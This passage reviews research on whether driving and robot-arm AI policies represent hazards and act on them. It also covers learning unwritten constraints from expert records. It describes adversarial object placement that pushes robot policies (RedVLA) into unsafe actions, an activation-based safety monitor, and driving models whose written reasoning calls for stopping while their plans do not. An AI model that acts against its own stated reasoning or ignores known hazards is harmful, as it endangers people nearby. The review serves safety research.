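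Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that features which reappear across starts carry most of the useful signal, while unstable features have little effect individually but often belong to a group of directions that does reappear. For example, one autoencoder might learn "cyclist on the left" and "cyclist on the right", and another "cyclist" and "something on the left". Both describe the same information, but an audit that listed the policy's hazards by feature would produce a different list for each autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule probably favours stable features, which would help explain the high agreement they found.

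It is also hard to tell whether one autoencoder is better than another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined the standard tests for autoencoders trained on language models. One test, much like the test for a specific hazard feature, deletes the features most closely tied to a concept and checks whether classifiers for related concepts suffer less than the classifier for that concept. With 50 features deleted, scores from repeated runs on the same autoencoder had a standard deviation of 23 per cent of their mean. With 500 deleted, the scores got worse as the autoencoder trained. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish four similar autoencoders with confidence. The robot studies didn't use these benchmarks, so their results don't depend on them, but robotics has no established alternative.

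### A failing attempt and a limit about to be broken

A feature for "this attempt is failing" is not a constraint signal. When feature 480 is active, the arm is often standing still beside a pot, which may not break any limit. A robot can also be carrying a bowl successfully to its destination while moving so fast that it is about to exceed a speed limit. A failure monitor would be correct to raise no alarm in that case, even though the robot would break the limit.

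None of the four studies reports a feature that indicates when a limit is about to be broken, and there seems to be no published example of one. The three robot studies used policies trained mainly by imitation, without a cost limit, and labelled features by outcomes, movements and the state of the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compares sparse features with the motion and visual content of a scene, which could reveal hazards but not how much of a budget remains. The board-game agent had to follow a rule, but any single move could break it, so a feature had no gradual approach to a limit to track.

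A Constrained Decision Transformer would be a better policy to test, because an operator can change its budget without changing the scene. Suppose a researcher records its activations with the hazard near or far and the remaining budget at 10 or 1. A hazard feature should be active whenever the hazard is near, and a budget feature whenever the budget is 1. A feature for an imminent violation should be active only when the hazard is near and the budget is 1. The policy might not have such a feature even if it handles the situation correctly, since a later layer could combine the hazard and budget features. In that case, the researcher would have to change those two features, separately and together, and measure how much earlier the policy brakes.

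## Does a policy that registers a hazard act on it?

Finding a hazard feature inside a driving policy doesn't show whether the car will brake. One way to test this is to add a hazard to a scene and compare the paths the policy plans with and without it. *ReactBench-AD* does this for six recent driving models. Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which build on a network trained to generate video.

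### One object added

The scenes are real recordings of a car driving at 5 to 40 km/h, edited to add a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. The added object is placed where the car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later in the recording, so a car that kept driving as recorded would hit it. The object appears consistently across the camera views and past frames, and only the pixels of the object and its shadow were changed. The scenes come from the public driving benchmark NAVSIM (3,228) and from recordings released by the chip maker NVIDIA (1,045).

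Each model plans once from the original images and once from the edited ones, with the same random seed. Call the two plans $y^O$ and $y^E$, and the edited scene $S^E$. The edit effect is

$$\Delta P = P(y^E; S^E) - P(y^O; S^E)$$

where $P$ is the share of plans that cause no collision and, where a map is available, stay on the road. Both plans face the inserted object when they are scored, although the model never saw it when making $y^O$. The second term therefore shows what would happen if the model ignored the object. If 5 of 100 original plans would have missed the pedestrian by luck and 23 of the edited plans miss, the edit effect is 18 percentage points.

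A model that ignores a pedestrian and one that brakes too late both score zero on this measure. The study therefore also reports the change in speed at contact and the trajectory invariance rate, which is the share of scenes in which the plans with and without the object differ by less than a small average distance. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, AutoVLA's rate for crossing pedestrians was 34.9 per cent. A high rate is good evidence that a model ignores the object, but a low rate doesn't show that it reacts sensibly, because a plan that swerves toward the pedestrian also counts as changed.

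### How the six models reacted

At least four of the models had a reinforcement learning stage. ReCogDrive and SimWAM learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA says it post-trained Alpamayo 2 Super, the version in the benchmark, with reinforcement learning, and *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026) says the same of Alpamayo 1.5. The title of AutoVLA's paper mentions reinforcement fine-tuning. *ReactBench-AD* doesn't describe DriveWAM's training stages.

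The table gives the edit effect in percentage points on the NAVSIM scenes, with the object two seconds ahead. This was usually the easiest distance.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
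| SimWAM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

The Alpamayo models did best even though NAVSIM's cameras and frame rate differ from those they were designed for. On NVIDIA's recordings, which suit them better, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 35.7 points with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. This was the best result in the study, but 62 per cent of the plans were still unsafe. When the other four models hit the object, their impact speed was less than 2 km/h lower than if they had not responded to it.

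The scenes left enough room for emergency braking, except for some at half a second, and excluding those changed the edit effect by at most 0.2 points. The objects were also realistic enough for an ordinary object detector to find 99.3 per cent of them. A further test used unedited images with a real stationary car ahead and changed only the speed given as input to ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM. With the car 1.5 seconds away, at most 1 per cent of the plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough.

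### Reasoning that calls for a stop

The Alpamayo models generate a short piece of reasoning before they plan a path, so we can compare the two. When a pedestrian was inserted into NVIDIA's recordings, the reasoning usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, and named the pedestrian. Most of the plans still didn't slow enough to avoid a collision.

Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that a standing pedestrian was in the lane in 60 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 did so in 56 per cent. But when they reported the pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5 ended its plan 13.0 km/h slower than it would have with no pedestrian there, and Alpamayo 2 only 7.7 km/h slower. At two seconds, Alpamayo 2's edit effect was 15.9 points, less than half that of Alpamayo 1.5.

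By contrast, when the inserted car was stationary, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning described it as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 2's in 24 per cent. Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning was mostly about keeping its distance, which is dangerous when the car ahead has stopped, although it would be sensible if the car were moving. Because the reasoning was already wrong, a gap between recognition and action can't explain the failure.

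To test whether the reasoning affects the plan, the researchers swapped the reasoning text between the original and edited versions of a scene. Plans were much safer when the images showed the object than when only the text mentioned it. When the object was visible, the text written for the edited scene led to safer plans than the text written for the original. The reasoning therefore has some influence, though less than the images. The swap may understate that influence, because the model may discount a warning about a pedestrian when the images show an empty road.

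Replacing the reasoning with fixed sentences avoids that conflict because the object stays visible. A sentence ordering an immediate full stop raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans without a collision by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still collided. No fixed sentence changed Alpamayo 2's collision-free rate by more than 2.6 points.

### Hiding the reasoning from the planner

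An attention knockout tested whether Alpamayo 2 generally relies less on its reasoning. In many networks, information can get around a blocked attention connection, but this is easier to rule out in the Alpamayo design. The language model processes the images before it writes the text, so its image activations can't contain anything about the text. A separate planning network then attends to both the image and text activations. Blocking its attention to the generated tokens therefore prevents the content of the reasoning from reaching the plan.

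The researchers hid those tokens in every layer of the planning network and rescaled the remaining attention weights. For comparison, they kept the reasoning and changed only the random noise the planner starts from. The figures are the average distance between the changed plan and the normal one over four seconds, in 300 scenes.

| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 0.89 m | 0.55 m |
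| New noise, same reasoning | 0.68 m | 0.69 m |

Hiding the written reasoning moved Alpamayo 2's plan 38 per cent less than the other model's, while new noise moved both models' plans by the same amount. Alpamayo 2 therefore depends less on its written reasoning, and is not just harder to influence in general. This partly explains why the fixed sentences had so little effect on it.

The experiment used the original scenes, without inserted objects, and the distances don't distinguish braking from steering or speeding up. It therefore can't show how much of the braking for a pedestrian depends on the text. Repeating it on the edited scenes and measuring the change in speed would show this.

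### A hazard that a probe can find

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) looks inside Alpamayo 1.5 for the cause of the gap. A car might fail to brake because the model's activations contain no information about the hazard, because its planner can't produce a stop, or because the information is present but has too little influence on the plan.

One study used pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A linear probe on the visual activations distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.998. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the obstacle, and this happened in every scene where the obstacle was 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late.

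The probe distinguished an obstacle from an empty road, which is easier than distinguishing a car that is about to cause a crash from one that will drive on. The original probe no longer worked in a second simulator built from real recordings. After refitting, it still separated vehicles from empty road more readily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. This matches Alpamayo's written reasoning, which often missed that a car was stationary. For cars, the activations may not clearly represent the danger, and part of the problem could be that the model doesn't recognize it. The pedestrian results are stronger evidence of a gap between recognizing a hazard and acting on it, because there the model wrote down the correct response and didn't carry it out.

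Cercola and colleagues argue that the plan follows the car's recent speed instead of the hazard. Across 273 real scenes, the planned distance had a rank correlation of +0.645 with the car's speed and +0.009 with the distance to a stationary object ahead. But most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, which didn't require braking, so a good driver's plan would hardly depend on their distance either. Removing the speed history also moved the plan along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. But any planner would show a large effect, since it can't tell how far the car will travel without knowing its speed.

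A test with a stopped car 8 metres ahead is more informative. When Cercola and colleagues turned the car sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts containing a demand to stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent. The planned distance barely changed, increasing by 0.41 metres. Turning the car also changed the images, so they treat this result only as supporting evidence.

All the plans so far were single predictions. A real car replans many times as it approaches an obstacle, so a later plan might correct an earlier one. In 24 replays that tested this, the car ahead stopped and Alpamayo had to brake to avoid it. Alpamayo slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with a run in which the other car drove on, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of the 24 replays.

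### Can the planner stop?

Alpamayo's planner starts from random noise and turns it into a path in a series of small steps, a method called flow matching. Cercola and colleagues left the network's weights unchanged and added a correction to each step:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + h\,v(x) - \eta\,\nabla E(x)$$

Here $x$ is the unfinished path, $v(x)$ is the change the network outputs given its inputs, and $h$ is the step size. $E$ grows when the path extends past a safe stopping point, which the researchers calculate from the obstacle's position and length. The last term moves the path in the direction that lowers $E$, and $\eta$ sets how far.

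With the exact position of the obstacle, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent. All remaining failures were at 8 metres, where there was sometimes too little room to stop. In the 24 replays, collisions fell from 13 to none, although the car typically stopped about 18 metres short.

The researchers conclude that the planner can stop and only lacks the right influence from the hazard. This may well be true, but the correction acts directly on the path, so some of the stopping comes from the correction rather than the network. A more direct test would be to strengthen the hazard information in the visual activations and let the planner respond, much as Jeon and colleagues corrected a driving policy's mispredictions about other cars. If the car then braked in time, this would show that the network can turn hazard information into a stop.

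They also replaced the exact position with an estimate read from Alpamayo's visual activations. On simulated sites that the readout hadn't been trained on, collisions in the plan fell from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent using the exact position. The activations therefore contain enough information about the obstacle's position to brake for it, at least in that simulator. But a separate readout had to extract that information, so this doesn't show that the planner uses it.

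### Better driving scores, weaker reactions

ReCogDrive and SimWAM released a model from each training stage, so *ReactBench-AD* could compare the stages. ReCogDrive's language model first learned driving tasks from labelled examples. Both models then learned to imitate human drivers, and were finally trained by reinforcement learning with NAVSIM's driving score as the reward. This score combines collisions, staying on the road, time-to-collision, progress and comfort.

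The table covers the 1,762 NAVSIM scenes in which the car was driving below 20 km/h and the object was two seconds ahead. At higher speeds, the edit effect was close to zero at every stage.

| Model and stage | Driving score | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, labelled examples | 84.1 | +2.38 | +4.99 | +10.39 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | +0.85 | +1.36 | +4.88 |
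| ReCogDrive, reinforcement | 90.8 | +0.51 | +0.62 | +3.29 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | +0.45 | +2.10 | +6.13 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement | 91.9 | +0.40 | +1.25 | +4.14 |

The driving score rose at every stage, while the reaction to every object fell. The researchers computed a paired 95 per cent interval for each change from the previous stage to check whether the change could be zero. SimWAM's drop for crossing pedestrians after reinforcement learning was one scene out of 1,762, so its interval has to include zero. The drops for stationary cars were 28 scenes for ReCogDrive and 35 for SimWAM, which are much less likely to be due to chance.

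The largest drop came before reinforcement learning, when ReCogDrive moved to imitation. The developers also changed the part of the network that outputs the path during that move, so we can't attribute the drop to imitation alone. We also don't know how much two training runs of the same stage would differ, since only one version of each has been released. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a higher driving score as evidence of better reactions to hazards. The researchers suggest that optimising for ordinary driving, where emergencies are rare, can weaken a model's response to them.

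### Why equally bad plans teach nothing

It might seem that adding dangerous scenes to reinforcement learning would fix this. Both models use variants of GRPO, a method that samples a group of plans for the same scene and compares their rewards. Plan $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes plans with positive weights more likely and plans with negative weights less likely. If one of eight plans avoids the pedestrian and earns 1 while the others earn 0, its weight is about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight hit the pedestrian and earn 0, no plan is better than average. The numerator is zero for every plan, so training changes nothing, even though all the plans were terrible.

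The researchers tested ReCogDrive after imitation training in 300 dangerous scenes. With eight plans per group, as in the model's own training, only 12.7 per cent of groups contained any difference in reward. With 32 plans, this rose to 26.3 per cent, but stayed at zero for stationary cars. Only 1.3 per cent of the larger groups would have reinforced a safe plan. In most of the other larger groups with a difference in reward, the reward favoured a plan that still drove into the pedestrian, because the scoring simulation moved the car slightly differently from the plan or counted a side-on graze as acceptable.

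A reward can therefore include a collision penalty without teaching the policy anything about avoiding collisions. A penalty that increased with impact speed might help, since the reward would then distinguish a plan that hits the pedestrian at 5 km/h from one that hits at 20 km/h.

### Training only the action head

The researchers used supervised training instead. ReCogDrive has a vision-language backbone that processes the image and an action head that produces the path. They froze the backbone after the imitation stage and trained only the head.

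Nobody had recorded how a human would respond to the inserted objects, so they constructed the target paths. Each target follows the original route but brakes at a constant rate:

$$a = \min\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2\Delta s},\ 8\ \mathrm{m/s^2}\right)$$

where $v_0$ is the car's speed and $\Delta s$ is the distance to a point one metre before the object. At 10 metres per second with 10 metres to go, the car brakes at 5 m/s². A third of the training scenes were dangerous. Another third had the same objects beside the car's path, where braking was unnecessary, and the rest were ordinary recordings. Training took only 276 updates.

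| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Edit effect, all objects and distances | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
| Change in speed at contact | −0.3 km/h | −9.9 km/h |
| Edit effect for animals, absent from training | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe plans with a real stationary car ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The model hardly became more cautious in general. In the original scenes, it shortened its path by a fifth or more in only 0.9 per cent of cases.

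*ReactBench-AD* infers from this that the frozen backbone already encoded whether the path ahead was blocked. The result does show that the backbone's output contained the necessary information, because the head receives the image only through the backbone. But the backbone might have represented only the position of the object and the course of the road, and the head might have learned to detect that the two overlap. The head is a Transformer, and the researchers updated all of its parameters, so it is far more flexible than a linear probe and can learn to compute a quantity that the backbone never represented.

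The small number of updates and the success with animals both support the researchers' view. So does the earlier version of the model, before the change of action head, which reacted to stationary cars about twice as strongly as the version after imitation. The result for cars is a little less convincing because, in the training data, cars in the way faced the same direction as the driver, while those beside the path faced the opposite direction. The head could therefore have learned partly to brake for the back of a car. Standing pedestrians faced the driver in both positions, so this can't explain the whole improvement.

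A linear probe on the frozen backbone, with the objects beside the path as a control, could help show whether the old policy registered the hazard. The same probe on the early layers of the head, before and after training, would show what the training changed. If the old head already distinguished blocked paths from clear ones, the old policy had the information but failed to brake. If only the new head does, training taught it to extract the information, and the part of the old policy that chooses the path never registered the hazard.

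### What robots attend to before an accident

Attention maps might offer a quicker way to tell whether a policy missed a hazard or noticed it and carried on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *RedVLA* with π0 and π0.5, two vision-language-action models for robot arms trained mainly by imitation. They put objects such as a knife or a wine bottle where the arm would move or grasp, and adjusted the position to make the robot do something unsafe. They succeeded in 93.2 per cent of trials with π0 and 95.5 per cent with π0.5.

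The study shows attention heatmaps for 11 unsafe runs. In seven, the heatmap covered the risky object, sometimes for nearly the whole run. In the other four, it covered the object little or not at all. π0.5 attended to a knife throughout one run, but in another it never attended to a cabinet its arm was stuck against. The same kind of accident can therefore happen whether or not the policy attends to the risky object. Zhang and colleagues call attention "diagnostic rather than causal", and they didn't test whether changing the attention weights would change the robot's behavior.

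In several of the study's examples, the robot picked up a knife lying on or near the object it was supposed to fetch. Strong attention to the knife could therefore mean that the robot mistook it for the target, rather than that it noticed a danger and ignored it. It would be useful to compare these heatmaps with heatmaps from safe runs with the same objects. The researchers had 200 such runs from π0, which they used to train a separate safety monitor on π0's activations.

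That monitor stopped the robot when its activations resembled those from unsafe runs. It reduced the share of unsafe runs from 90.9 to 31.4 per cent on tasks it had been trained on, and from 98.3 to 46.7 per cent on two new tasks. The activations evidently contained signs of danger that π0 didn't act on. However, every safe run in the training data completed its task, while many of the unsafe ones didn't, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognise failing attempts.

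## Can attention recover constraints that nobody wrote down?

Doctors and drivers respect many limits that nobody has written down as a cost function. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning estimates such limits from records of expert behaviour. Given a known reward, it searches for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the experts avoided. Some versions use attention to mark the moments in a record that matter most for the limit, so they may seem to offer the constraint signal that is hard to find inside trained policies.

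### A square that nobody enters

Suppose workers cross a room of three by three squares, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right. Each move reduces the reward by 1 point. The direct route through the centre takes two moves, and the routes along the top and bottom take four. Nothing marks the centre, yet all ten recorded workers go round it, five along the top and five along the bottom.

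Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that this literature commonly assumes experts who usually, but not always, choose the best option. The probability of a route $\xi$ with reward $R(\xi)$ is then

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

if the route avoids the forbidden set $C$, and 0 otherwise. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all permitted routes. If these three routes are the only ones and nothing is forbidden, each detour has a probability of 0.107. If the centre is forbidden, each has a probability of 0.5. Forbidding the centre therefore makes the ten records about five million times as likely.

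Larger problems have too many routes to list, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then extends the constraint to states that the policy visits and the experts don't. It stops when the policy behaves like the experts. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the second step as training a classifier to distinguish the policy's states from the experts'.

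The survey also warns that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. The workers may be allowed to cross the centre but dislike it because the floor is wet. A penalty of 10 points for entering it would produce almost the same records as a ban. Treating the reward as known removes this ambiguity only if the assumed reward is correct.

### Doses in intensive care

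Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, applied the idea to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained with DDPG, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for doctors. Because patients tolerate different doses, the researchers tried to learn the limit from treatment records instead of setting a fixed cap.

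Their model, the Constraint Transformer, receives a patient's states and the doses given, in steps of four hours. A causal Transformer turns each step into a vector that may also contain information from earlier steps. This matters because doctors may treat two patients with the same current readings differently if their histories differ. An additional attention layer then computes a cost $c_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for each step, and the cost of the whole record is

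$$C(\tau) = \sum_t w_t c_t$$

The weight $w_t$ is the average attention that step $t$ receives from all steps in the record, including later ones. If three steps have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the weighted total is 0.60, and the third step contributes 0.54 of it.

This layer is easier to interpret than most attention layers because its values are single numbers instead of vectors, so each step's position adds exactly $w_t c_t$ to the total. But a high cost at the third step could still come from a dose given at the first, because the causal Transformer has already passed information between the steps.

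Training also needs examples of unsafe treatment, which researchers can't collect by experimenting on patients. Fang and colleagues generated them with a second model, similar to a Decision Transformer, that predicts the next dose, the patient's next state and the reward. They gave it a patient's initial state and a very high target return, then let it continue for ten steps. The reasoning is that a policy can often only beat the experts' reward by breaking a limit that they respect. The Constraint Transformer then learns to assign high costs to the generated records $\tau_v$ and low costs to the real ones $\tau_e$, following the gradient

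$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_v}\left[\nabla \log C(\tau_v)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau_e}\left[\nabla \log C(\tau_e)\right]$$

This rewards any difference between generated and real records, even one unrelated to safety. Most generated variables were in the legal range over 99 per cent of the time, but gender and hospital readmission were in range only 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The model could therefore recognise many generated records by an impossible entry for gender. The target return also made little difference to the final policy. Raising it from 1 to 50 changed the combined score described below from 54.3 to 55.1, well within the reported variation of almost 2 points. If the high target made the generated treatment unsafe, we might expect raising it to have a larger effect.

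### What the clinical results show

The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, with 14,313 sepsis patients for training and 6,275 for validation. Fang and colleagues could not try the policy on patients, so they compared its doses with those the doctors had given. They took equal numbers of patients who had survived and died, found the half whose actual doses were closest to the policy's, and calculated the share of survivors in that half. If closeness to the policy's doses were unrelated to survival, that share would be about 50 per cent.

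The best results came from a Constrained Decision Transformer trained with the learned cost.

| Policy | Fluids | Vasopressors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51.0 | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer, no cost | 56.5 | 62.5 | 58.9 |
| Same, with a hand-written cost | 54.7 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Same, learned cost without the attention layer | 56.7 | 62.5 | 59.1 |
| Same, full learned cost | 57.2 | 65.2 | 60.0 |

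The paper highlights an 8.85-point improvement over DDPG, but the policy without any cost already improves on DDPG by 7.75 points. The attention layer adds 2.7 points for vasopressors and less than 1 point on the other two measures.

The score may favour low doses. Doctors usually give more vasopressor to sicker patients, who die more often, so a policy that gives almost none will tend to match the doses survivors received. The policy with the hand-written cost scored 59.9 per cent for vasopressors, even though it never recommended more than 0.0011 micrograms, which Fang and colleagues call insufficient for treatment.

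The learned cost eliminated vasopressor doses above 0.75 and sudden changes of that size. Fang and colleagues say this did not make the policy too conservative. But the highest dose the policy recommended was 0.11, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that the paper gives as typical. The paper also reports that this policy's doses typically differed from the doctors' by 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that gives no vasopressors. Doses between 0 and 0.11 can't produce such a gap, so the two results must use different scales or contain an error.

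### Is the learned cost interpretable?

Fang and colleagues chose attention partly because they expected its weights to show what the model bases its decisions on. As evidence, they show that the cost is higher for patients with higher mortality, more organ failure, or blood pressure and heart rate outside the safe range. Without the attention layer, the cost no longer rose with mortality or organ failure. The model has therefore learned something about real patients in addition to how to spot generated records.

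However, these plots show the total cost rather than the weights on individual steps. Removing the whole layer shows that it matters to the model, but not that a heavily weighted step was the dangerous one. Fang and colleagues report no test that changed individual weights and no review by clinicians. A useful test would be to replace the most heavily weighted dose with an ordinary one and check whether the cost falls more than after a similar change elsewhere. Clinicians could also mark the critical steps in a set of records without seeing the weights.

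It is also unclear whether the cost represents a constraint. Organ failure shows that a patient is very ill, which can happen even under perfect treatment. A cost that rises with organ failure could be a risk signal instead, and a policy trained on it would learn to avoid signs of illness as well as unsafe doses. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the recorded doctors treated patients optimally, which may not be true.

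### Blaming a step when only the episode has a label

A related problem arises when a constraint written in ordinary language depends on an earlier event. Suppose the rule is "After you touch lava, don't step on grass." An agent that touches lava at step 7 and steps on grass at step 16 incurs a cost only at step 16, and it has to learn that touching the lava contributed to that cost.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, trained a model to identify the step at which an agent breaks a written rule. A language model turns the rule into a vector $L$, and a causal Transformer turns the agent's history up to each step $t$ into a vector $H_t$. Training moves $L$ closer to the history vector at the step where the violation occurs and away from the vectors for earlier steps. When the similarity between $L$ and $H_t$ exceeds a threshold, the system reports a violation and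 assigns a cost of 1. On test data, it detected 98 per cent of violations, and 81 per cent of the violations it reported were real.

For earlier steps, the model converts the similarity between $H_t$ and $L$ into an attention score between 0 and 1. It multiplies $H_t$ by this score and passes the result, together with $L$, to a small network that outputs a cost $\hat c_t$. Another network predicts a total cost $\hat C$ for the episode from the text alone. Training reduces

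$$\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \hat c_t - \hat C\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the step of the violation.

This loss constrains the total cost but not how it is divided among the steps. If $\hat C$ is 0.6 and there are three earlier steps, costs of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 fit as well as three costs of 0.2. Both networks could also reduce the loss by always predicting almost zero, because $\hat C$ is itself a prediction. Any sensible division has to come from the history and text vectors, and from using one network for many different episodes. The similarity training also works against assigning cost to early steps, because it lowers the score of every step before the violation, including the one on which the agent touched lava.

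Dong and colleagues illustrate the result with three episodes. Under the rule about lava and grass, the model assigned larger costs to the steps on lava and small, rising costs as the agent later approached grass. In an episode that allowed eight contacts with lava, the cost was highest at the eighth. In the third, where lava took 3 health points and grass took 2, the model assigned lava the higher cost. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the model assigns costs to the right steps. The researchers had already written programs to check each rule, so they could have extended them to mark the steps that brought a violation closer and compared those steps with the predicted costs.

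The training results are stronger. Agents had to collect objects on a grid or steer a simulated robot to a goal, and each episode had a written rule. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a violation for three safe-learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | True cost at violation | Predicted cost at violation | Predicted cost at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 56% | 28% |
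| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 23% | 10% |

Predicted step costs beat the true cost in every row because they give the agent feedback before it is too late. But they could help even without assigning cost to the right steps, since an agent penalized for every contact with lava will also break fewer rules about lava followed by grass. Training another set of agents with the same total cost spread evenly over the steps would show how much it matters which steps receive the cost.

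### The attention belongs to the constraint model

In both systems, the attention that assigns cost is part of a model of the constraint, and a separate network chooses the actions. Even if the constraint model describes the experts' limit perfectly, it may not show why the agent trained on it acts as it does.

The sepsis results show how a policy could satisfy a learned constraint without representing it. Suppose the Constraint Transformer gives most of its weight to steps where the dose changed abruptly. A policy trained on that cost could avoid abrupt changes by comparing each dose with the last one, or by keeping every dose tiny. If no dose exceeds 0.11, no change can either, so the second approach would work without representing changes. The policy of Fang and colleagues, whose maximum dose is 0.11, may work this way. It has its own attention layers, which the study did not examine.

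The separation is less complete in the system of Dong and colleagues. Their policy starts with copies of the constraint model's two encoders. Training continues to adjust the copies, while the originals stay fixed. The policy therefore receives a vector for the rule and one for the agent's history, but not the attention scores or step costs. Because the rule has its own vector, a researcher could place the agent in front of lava, keep its observation and history the same, and replace the vector for "don't touch lava" with the one for "don't touch water". If the agent then crosses the lava, but doesn't when given the vector for a rewording of the original rule, the policy is using the rule. Dong and colleagues don't report such a test.

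### The tree and the point of no return

Even a perfect constraint model may not recover the limit that the experts had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the failure set, where something has already gone wrong, from the larger set of states in which failure has become inevitable. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube.

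Suppose a car on a narrow track can brake at 8 m/s² but has no room to steer round a fallen tree. At 20 m/s, it needs 25 metres to stop. If it is travelling at that speed 15 metres from the tree, it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. A driver who never crashes is never in this state, so that driver's records contain neither the state nor the crash.

Qadri and colleagues prove that observing safe behaviour can't show whether an expert is avoiding the failure set or the tube. An expert who avoids the tree must also avoid every state from which hitting it is inevitable. Those states make up the tube, which includes the failure set, so avoiding the tube also means avoiding the tree. The best policies under the two constraints are therefore identical.

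They also prove which set the inference recovers under ideal conditions. The best classifier gives a state $s$ the score

$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where each $\rho$ is how often the learner or the expert visits that state. If an unconstrained learner visits it twice as often as the expert, the score is about 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite. This happens throughout the tube, so the classifier marks the whole tube as forbidden. The proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who varies enough to visit every safe state sometimes.

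The researchers tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. One car could change its speed and direction quickly, while the other had less than half as much control. The less agile car had a larger set of states from which a crash was unavoidable, and its inferred constraint was also larger. Both inferred sets resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed, with some errors where demonstrations were sparse. For the agile car, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers have come to believe their methods recover the obstacle itself because they often use such agile systems.

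A learned constraint can therefore be wrong for another vehicle. A truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid being 40 metres from the tree at that speed, although the car could still stop with 15 metres to spare. Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid.

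The result also affects what a researcher should look for inside a policy. Someone who assumes the learned constraint means "tree ahead" might train a probe for the tree's position, but the car's ability to stop in time is the better match. That ability depends on speed and braking power as well as distance from the tree, and in the terms used for driving policies it is closer to a risk signal than to a rule about trees.

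### Experts who want different things

The proof assumes that experts visit every safe state, but real experts often skip some out of habit. Suppose all ten workers in the three-by-three room go along the top. Forbidding the centre still explains the records much better, but also forbidding a square on the bottom route then doubles the likelihood of each worker's record. The algorithm may infer that the bottom is forbidden too, when the workers just had no reason to go there.

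Experts with different preferences can help reveal unwritten constraints, because they visit different places. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such mixed records that does not use attention. The algorithm sorts the records into groups, estimates what each group prefers, and looks for forbidden squares that all groups share. It considers only squares that no expert entered, and marks one as forbidden if doing so raises the average log-likelihood per record by more than a threshold.

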